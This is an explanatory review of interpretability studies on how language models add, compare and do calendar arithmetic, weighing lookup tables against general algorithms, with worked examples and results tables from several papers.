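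When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only 1% of GPT-J's neurons and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages, the model still completed 80% of the test problems. They then described the input to each remaining neuron with a formula made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using 27 fitted numbers per neuron. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of that performance. Together, these results suggest that the wave description of this 1% is enough for roughly 60% of the problems that GPT-J can solve.

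The weak point is the rotation itself. To add two angles, a network could use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b),

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in the model. They have good evidence for the codes that go in and the code that comes out, and much less for what happens in between. Another method, or a small table of remainders, could produce the same output code. They also found that the code for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. In GPT-J, the main direction of the number code jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. That is a sign of a range-bound mechanism, even if the rotation is general within its range.

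Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already distinguished low-frequency Fourier features from high-frequency ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model got 99.74% of new pairs right. A table of the training pairs would have covered none of these new pairs, and a table that ignored the order of the numbers would have covered at most about 80%.

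The model approached its answers gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its leading candidate was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From both | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9 | 99.1 | 35.9 |
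| Fast (periods of about 10 or less) | 27.1 | 78.4 | 98.1 |

The two changes also produced different errors. Removing the slow waves from the MLPs made answers wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from attention made answers wrong by less than 6. So the slow waves encode magnitude, and the model computes the sum's approximate size and its remainders in separable ways, both of which it needs.

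Models without fine-tuning made similar mistakes. For GPT-J, 93% of the errors were multiples of 10, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all of them were. We'd expect this if the models computed the last digit exactly and the size of the answer approximately, but a digit-by-digit method that mishandles carries would also produce such errors.

Zhou and colleagues traced the fast waves to pre-trained number embeddings by training GPT-2 small from scratch on these additions. It reached only 53.95% accuracy, but 100% when they gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. The small model could apparently learn to add when given a good representation of numbers, but could not learn such a representation from the sums alone.

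### A table that generalises

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku that divide addition in a similar way. They traced the paths for 36 + 59 with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several layers. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

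The feature for 6 and 9 is an entry in the table that children learn at school. It covers 200 of the 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), explains why a network might need such entries. A simple neuron fires when p(a) + q(b) is positive, where p and q are any functions of the two numbers. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then

p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) > 0.

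The same four terms also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6, so the neuron must fire for at least one of those as well. A neuron of this kind can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but table entries can serve as the intermediate step. The argument doesn't apply to neurons that multiply two sums, as Llama 3's do.

Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path shut down, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the rough-size features instead, the last-digit path kept working. The exact answers are hard to explain. You'd get 98 if both numbers ended in 9, but by the same logic suppressing the feature for the 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

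The feature for 6 and 9 also fires outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical observations, it fires where a measurement began at minute 6 and should end at minute 45, because the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also fires in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so that volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

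The entry is memorised, in the sense that knowing 6 + 9 doesn't help with 6 + 8. But the model applies it to any numbers with those last digits, in very different texts. It can also use a stored sum as an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote an answer of 9, and other features that respond to the multiplication shift the result towards 27. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

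When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore poor evidence in this dispute.

Llama 3 also seems to work on separate digits, even though it receives each number up to 999 as one token. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) looked for neurons that respond to one digit position. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the neurons for the units digit with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer became 573, with only the last digit taken from the second sum.

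In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version. These problems involved no carries, so each digit could be computed independently. The groups together contained an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer, so this mechanism is much less compact than the one Nikankin and colleagues describe.

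### Six months after August

A model might use the same mechanism to add numbers and to answer questions that contain no plus sign. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle on which it represents the months.

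Researchers used distributed alignment search to follow the starting month and the number of months to add through the network. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap either one separately, and the output changed as predicted in over 95% of cases. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer worked nearly every time. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The circular representation of the months didn't appear at the last token position until layers 22 to 25, too late to have been used to compute the answer.

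The same layer does the same job for weekdays, hours and plain sums, so the researchers could patch between tasks. When they copied the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

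In the other direction, they pasted "six months after August" into a sum, and the model answered 14. These patches worked in over 60% of cases, if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The patches never made the model name a month. They also gave different answers for 3 and 15, although both stand for March, so the model had not reduced the sum to a month by this point.

The model sometimes computed the right sum but still named the wrong month. It got "twenty months after October" wrong, but when its activations from that question were patched into a plain addition problem, it output 30, the correct sum. Of the patches from month questions it had answered wrongly, 63% gave the correct sum. In those cases, the model failed after the addition, when converting the number to a month.

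Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, do most of this adding. Feucht and colleagues selected a neuron if the part of its output vector that lies along the directions for the sum was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole vector. They also selected neurons separately for each of the other tasks, and found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one of the neurons for hours. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers.

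The 28 neurons form groups that each work with one period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's plain-language account of the study, explains the method with 6 + 8. With period 2, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0. With period 5, it is 1 + 3 = 4. With period 10, it is 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4. These results show that the sum ends in 4, and the longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

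The neurons with short periods help separate the right answer from nearby numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

This reuse is strong evidence against a separate table for each task. A table for months would store February under "August" and "six". It would not use the number 14, so a patch from "6 + 8 =" should not affect the lookup. Lack of space does not explain the reuse either, because the questions in the study would need only 288 entries for months, 98 for weekdays and 1,152 for hours, which is very little for a model with eight billion parameters.

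We can't tell from this sharing whether parts of the common mechanism are memorised. In the hours task, one neuron with period 5 fires when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. This closely resembles one cell of an addition table for remainders. But full tables for periods 5 and 10 would have 125 cells, so 28 neurons can't cover them with one cell each. The neurons must produce the answers jointly, and within each group their outputs add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle.

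The model may also have memorised the conversions at the start and end of the calculation. It has to turn August into 8 and 14 into February, and Feucht and colleagues didn't study how it turns 14 into February. The errors with sums such as 30 would fit a stored list that works best for familiar cases. The model was also surprisingly bad at answering direct questions about remainders after division by 7, 12 and 24, so it probably doesn't apply a general rule for these cycles.

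The evidence for the waves is also limited. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for them on plain sums, then used the probes to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only when they made the waves ten times as strong as normal. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete for this reason. The study also covers only one model and only addition questions. It didn't include questions such as how many months there are from July to September, so we don't know whether the same neurons help to compare numbers.

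### Sharing across formats, images and operations

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons by importance separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less when less important neurons were included. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kinds of rule in each format.

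Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons fire, not from separate circuits. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer takes shape, so the procedure may simply have copied over the finished answer. The result shows that each format can use what these neurons produce, but a single lookup table shared by all formats would give the same result.

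Pictures of sums are a harder case because the model doesn't receive the numbers as text tokens. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested Gemma4-12B-it on additions and subtractions in text and in images. For each of the four combinations, they found 22 directions that control the answer. They then used the directions from one combination in another:

| Change between the two combinations | Effect recovered with the same directions | Effect recovered after a rotation and rescaling |
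|---|---|---|
| Addition to subtraction or back, same medium | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Text to image or back, same operation | 53.2% | 91.4% |

So the model arranges numbers in nearly the same way for text and images, but at a different angle in its internal state. A random rotation didn't work. The researchers made these swaps in layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its answer. The result is therefore evidence of how the model encodes the answer, but not much evidence of how it calculated it.

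That code contains more than the next digit. Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, and 13 of the 22 directions have almost no effect on the digit it is about to write. Juan and colleagues swapped these 13 between answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed as predicted in 77.6% of cases. The model evidently represents the whole number before it writes the first digit.

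Addition and subtraction share fewer neurons than this common code might suggest. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for no other. Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, and found that 19% overlapped for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. These are different models from Gemma 4, but a model could plausibly have both a shared code for numbers and partly separate neurons for each task that uses them. Qwen2.5 compares numbers in a similar way, with one scale for their size and many neurons that each compare within a limited range.

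### Rules and waves as descriptions of the same neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into two camps, one that finds algorithms in language models and one that finds heuristics. At the level of single neurons, the two camps mostly describe the same thing. A neuron that fires for even results has period 2, and one that fires for a certain last digit has period 10. A neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 has a single-humped response, which a few long-period waves can approximate. *Circuit Tracing* reports that some of Claude's features respond much like the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves, and that together the features look like high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method.

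Any pattern of responses to 100 numbers is a sum of 100 waves, so the wave description always fits, but it is informative only if a few periods are enough. Often they aren't quite. For example, Claude has features for sums that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these simply. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account "only a partial view" for a similar reason.

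How much waves explain also varies between models. Juan and colleagues kept only the most wave-like half of the answer directions. This half recovered 84% of the full set's effect in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it. Much of the detailed evidence for waves comes from Llama 3 and GPT-J, so it may overstate how important waves are in newer models.

The two accounts differ in how the pieces fit together. A bag of heuristics produces the right answer because enough independent rules happen to favour it, whereas the pieces of the Clock algorithm carry out a single operation that works the same way for all numbers. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are closer to the Clock algorithm, since each group jointly computes one remainder. But this doesn't show that the model performs a rotation, and nobody has isolated that step in a large model.

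Either kind of mechanism could stop working outside a certain range. A wave with period 10 treats 14 and 114 alike, so the remainder part of the calculation could in principle extend to numbers of any size, as long as the model can place them on the circle. The model has to get the size of the number from somewhere else. When Feucht and colleagues pasted a question about months into a sum and got 114 instead of 14, the model had the remainders right but the hundreds wrong.

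## Evidence from training and from removing weights

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which GPT-J adds two angles, but researchers have found that step in much smaller networks that they trained themselves. These researchers also know which pairs of numbers the networks were trained on, so they can test the networks on new pairs.

### From a table to an algorithm

In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, as the hours do at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 45 gives 32. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

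The model soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on unseen pairs, as a lookup table would. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network places each number n on five circles, at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. It then combines the two numbers with the cosine identity from the account of GPT-J and its counterpart for sines:

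sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

On the circle with k = 14, 100 is at 140.2° and 45 is at 207.1°. The cosine of the sum, cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), is (−0.768)(−0.890) − (0.640)(−0.455) = 0.975. This is the cosine of 347.3°, the angle of 32 on that circle.

The network scores each candidate answer c with cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other, and adds up the scores from the five circles. With equal weights, three of the candidates score as follows:

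| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 33 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 40 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first circle can barely tell 32 from 40, but the others can.

Nanda and colleagues found the products from the identities in the MLP. Along one direction for k = 14, for example, its activity was close to 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance along each of ten such directions, two for each circle. Keeping only these directions halved the network's loss (the penalty that training reduces), while removing them made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

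Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how far it had developed at each point in training. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the algorithm's five frequencies in the network's output and tested how well the algorithm worked alone. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested how well the remainder, including anything memorised, worked on the training pairs.

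| Passes through the training pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High | The algorithm forms and takes over on the training pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | The memorised part disappears |

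For thousands of training passes, the network contained both the lookup table and the algorithm, although the algorithm barely improved its accuracy on unseen pairs. The network grokked only with weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards smaller values, or a similar pressure. Such pressure favours the algorithm, which needs smaller weights than the table. With enough training pairs, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

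### Different algorithms from the same data

Later work showed that networks don't all settle on this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used Nanda's method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. Others had the same circular codes but averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is near. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices. On one circle, it gives a candidate c the score

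|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, for which this happens on different pairs. When the researchers kept one circle in one such network, it was right on 32.8% of pairs. With three circles it was right on 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles was right on all of them.

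The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Networks with standard attention tended to learn the Clock, which requires multiplication, and those with fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza. The switch between the two was sharp, and where it occurred depended on the network's width. Across a range of attention settings, only 34% of successful one-layer networks had circular codes. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain their algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one-layer MLPs also used far more frequencies than one-layer transformers, and looks for a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits.

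A circular number code in a large model doesn't show that the model adds angles. A Pizza network is hard to classify as either an algorithm or a bag of heuristics, because it combines the outputs of several parts that are unreliable on their own. But each part applies one formula to every pair of numbers, unlike a heuristic that covers only results between 150 and 180.

A general mechanism can also look disorderly if researchers list the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found representations that used every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that only a few frequencies remain after re-indexing each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. The network had turned multiplication into addition of these logarithms.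 Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

### Comparing memorised facts

In addition modulo 113, no number is larger or smaller than another, because 112 is followed by 0. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied comparison directly in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained eight-layer transformers of GPT-2's design on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute was randomly given one of 20 possible values. The networks saw all 20,000 facts. They also saw comparisons, such as which of two entities was younger, but only between facts from a randomly chosen 90%. In one run they saw about 130,000 comparisons, roughly 1% of those possible.

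The network learned to answer new comparisons between facts from the 90%. It also succeeded on the other 10%, which it had seen stated but never compared with anything. Both abilities appeared only through grokking, long after the network had fitted its training data.

The results were different for composition, where the network had to chain two facts. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", for example, it had to combine the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. After about 14,000 steps, the network fitted its training data but got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. But after two million steps, it had still not learned to combine facts from the held-out group.

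Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the networks store facts. To compare two ages, a network looks up both at once in its lower layers and compares them in its upper layers, so it needs only one copy of the facts, which includes the held-out ones. To chain two facts, a network looks up the first in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so it needs a second copy of the facts there. Training does not reward copying a fact that never appears as a second step. When they made the upper layers share the weights of the lower ones, the network began to combine held-out facts, though slowly.

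The amount of storage each solution needs also helps to explain the grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses training as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. In the comparison task, the memorising circuit would have to store about 150,000 items (20,000 facts and 130,000 comparisons), while the generalising circuit needs the 20,000 facts and a way to compare values. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit because it has less to store. In the composition task, the model generalised faster when there were more combinations per fact, but adding entities without changing that ratio made no difference.

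These results rule out a memorised table of entity pairs, but not one of value pairs. A complete table for 20 values has only 400 cells, and each pair appeared more than 300 times on average in the 130,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues held out facts about entities but no pairs of values, so their network could have retrieved two ages and looked up the answer in such a table.

A harder version of the task gives somewhat better evidence of an order. The researchers left out the values of the held-out group and gave only comparisons between those entities and others, more than 50 per entity on average. The network then got 99.3% of new comparisons within the group right, where guessing would get 33.3%, and it could state most of the missing values. It had evidently used the comparisons to work out where each entity belonged among the 20 values. But it could still represent those values either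 as positions on a scale or as 20 separate items with stored relations.

Later studies of composition revise parts of this account. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, on familiar kinds of data, networks with shared weights follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking, so grokking may mostly connect memorised facts to a path that already exists. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) disputes the claim that composition can't extend beyond the training distribution.

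### When the procedure comes first

Language models don't train on one small set of problems thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment at which a model went from memorising to generalising. Models memorised different parts of their training data at different times, and the related skills improved later, also at different times. A pre-trained model could therefore still be memorising one kind of sum after it has learned a general method for another. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of a shift from memorising to generalising in Pythia's arithmetic, but they didn't examine checkpoints from the earliest part of training.

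The order can even be reversed. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on 90,000 arithmetic problems using numbers of up to three digits, with solutions in Indonesian worked from left to right. These were less than 5% of the two million possible problems, yet the model ended up solving over 80% of unseen ones.

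The model learned the structure of the method first. Even when it got under 10% of answers right, blocking its attention to the step it needed next did more harm than blocking its attention to an irrelevant step. Most of its mistakes were in sums of small numbers within the solution, and these made the final answer wrong. As those mistakes became rarer, accuracy rose to about 60%.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this later stage to mental arithmetic, in which people remember small sums instead of calculating them. Their evidence is that the right digit became easier to read from the last layers just before the model wrote it, but this would also happen if the model had learned to calculate the digit. Still, the sequence fits a digit table with a place-value rule, if the model learned the rule before filling in the table. The order is probably due to the worked solutions, which spell out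 the procedure, whereas Nanda's network saw only answers.

### Removing weights that few texts use

Researchers can't retrain a large model for every test, but they can remove some of its weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that a model uses to recite memorised text and found that removing them also damaged the model's arithmetic.

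Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. If a researcher moves a trained model's weights a small distance ε along some direction, the loss rises by about

½ × curvature × ε²,

so high curvature means that a small change does a lot of harm. Over a collection of texts, the curvature is the average of the curvatures for the individual texts. Suppose that one direction matters only for reciting a single passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on 9,999 others. Its average is 0.01. A direction that belongs to a mechanism used by every text, with a curvature of only 2 on each, has an average of 2. Memorised passages depend on their weights very sensitively, but each passage depends on different weights, so those weights look unimportant in the average. Shared mechanisms score high because their effects add up.

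Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The full curvature calculation would be too large, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. It breaks a weight matrix into components that each connect one input direction to one output direction. It then estimates each component's curvature by multiplying how strongly the input direction is active by how strongly the loss responds to the output direction. They estimated both quantities from about 20 million tokens. In the MLPs of layers 23 to 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

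| Ability | Share of the original performance left |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The range for mathematics doesn't include every arithmetic test. On one set of multi-step calculations, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of its original level. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

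The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but that doesn't explain the loss of arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also tested a method that learns from known memorised passages which individual weights to switch off. It harmed ordinary prediction about as much as the edit did and cut exact recitation of training passages to 6%, yet accuracy on the multi-step calculations only fell to 27.2%. Removing much of the recitation therefore doesn't have to remove arithmetic. Both depend on low-curvature directions, but not necessarily the same ones.

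A school problem about sheep shows how specific the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and the edited model wrote the same reasoning, correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answered 260, but the edited model answered 220. Other solutions changed more than this one.

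### Memorised sums or a narrow calculation

Merullo and colleagues allow two explanations for this kind of error. OLMo may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them precisely with directions that it uses for few other texts. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's plain-language account, compares the result to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, where they say that the low-curvature directions could equally belong to a sophisticated structure like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

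Curvature doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures how much of the sampled text depends on a direction. Most text contains no sums, so even a mechanism that adds perfectly could have low curvature. After the edit, accuracy on factual questions hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. Both kinds of fact have to come from memory, so the edit separates common from rare at least as much as it separates general from memorised.

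A third possible explanation is that removing weights from layers 23 to 25 left OLMo's addition intact but damaged the step that turns a finished sum into an answer. The later MLPs perform this step in GPT-J, and OLMo may work in a similar way.

The method picks out memorisation in networks where researchers know what had to be memorised. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures. After a similar edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated the curvature of each layer exactly in smaller networks. One was a transformer that first learned to solve new regression problems from examples in its prompt, then lost some of that ability as it memorised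 its training problems. Removing low-curvature directions from one of its MLPs restored about half of what it had lost.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that the separation depends on the layer and on the data used to measure curvature. In an image classifier trained with some wrong labels, curvature measured on correctly labelled pictures separated the general task from the memorised labels. When they included the wrongly labelled pictures and looked at the network as a whole, curvature no longer separated the two.

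This dependence could be used to test the two explanations for OLMo. A researcher could measure curvature using only half of all additions of two numbers below 1,000, remove the low-curvature directions, and test the model on both halves. If each sum has its own entry, the entries for the other half would have almost no curvature in the sample, so the model would lose them first. If all sums share a calculation, the directions it uses would have high curvature in the sample, and the model should do about equally well on both halves. The difference in accuracy between the halves matters more than the overall drop, because the edit could damage any mechanism.

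The way the researcher divides the sums would determine which kinds of memorisation the test can detect:

| Mechanism | Random halves | Split by the size of the result | Last digits 6 and 9 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of whole sums | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap |
| Heuristics for ranges | Little gap | Large gap | Little gap |
| Table of digit sums | Little gap | Little gap | Large gap |
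| General calculation | Little gap | Little gap | Little gap |

Nanda's network could be used to check the method. It relied on memorised pairs after 1,400 passes and on the Fourier algorithm after 14,000, so the test should show a large gap at the first point and little or none at the second. The same design would work for comparisons such as 32 with 45, which Merullo and colleagues did not test separately.

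## Why intermediate mechanisms survive the tests

How a researcher divides the sums affects what the curvature test can detect, and other kinds of evidence have a similar weakness. A mechanism that combines general steps with stored pieces can look like a number representation in one test and a lookup table in another.

### A rule and a table with the same answers

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", where

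x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done so far fits both plus and quus, but the answer under quus is 5. The sceptic argues that nothing in the person's past use of "plus" makes 125 the right answer.

The greater-than test has the same limitation. GPT-2's answers for start years from 02 to 98 are consistent with "greater than", but they are equally consistent with a function that matches it on those years and puts all longer numbers in reverse order.

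In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher apply Kripke's argument to language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 50,000 additions of numbers with up to 15 digits, then used linear probes on pairs of numbers below 1,000 to see what the model's state contained just before the answer. They also trained a second version with extra number codes and a reward for making digits and carries readable:

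| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra number training |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number (chance is 10%) | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of the second number (chance is 10%) | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Last digit of the sum (chance is 10%) | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Correct sums, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct sums, 16 or 17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Correct sums, 18 or 19 digits | 0% | 0.1% |

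Neither version can be a table of whole sums, because there are about 10³⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 15 digits. They also haven't learned general addition, because their results match addition only for numbers up to a certain size, as with Kripke's function quus.

The 12.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of the sums in the probe test have four digits, and Llama 3's tokenizer puts the fourth digit in a separate token, so the model doesn't have to compute that digit yet. The state could also contain the digit in a form that a linear probe can't read. The second version is more informative because it made the last digit of the sum readable and still failed on longer numbers.

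That failure doesn't have to come from the adding itself. Barman and colleagues point out that longer numbers are also harder to represent. When they gave Qwen3-0.6B a position code that marks each digit's column, its accuracy rose from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training. The code doesn't help with carries, so part of the trouble was lining up the digits.

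Kripke's puzzle is less severe for a network than for a person. The network's weights determine its answer to every input that fits in its context, so researchers can run the untested cases or look for a component that behaves differently on numbers above a certain size. Kripke rejected a similar appeal to people's dispositions, partly because people are disposed to make mistakes, and networks make mistakes too. If a model gets 2% of its carries wrong, it could be adding with occasional errors, or computing a slightly different function perfectly.

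Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss this kind of case in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An algorithm that includes all the exceptions matches the network exactly, but they suggest that a simpler algorithm without them may explain more, either because it predicts better or because a larger system treats the exceptions as errors and corrects them. Kripke's solution relies on a community's practice of correcting its members, and *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly appeals to the norms of language. Such norms can establish that 125 is the right answer, but not how a model arrives at it.

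### Backup routes

A correct answer doesn't show which method a model used, even when the prompt specifies one. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a digit-by-digit rule for addition and asked it to write down every step. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, its steps led to 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it evidently had another way to get the sum.

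A single forward pass can also contain several routes to an answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, and its total effect, which is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should usually be larger because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

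The later layers were making up for the damage. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than it had before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. A middle layer that contributes 10 to the logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 3.

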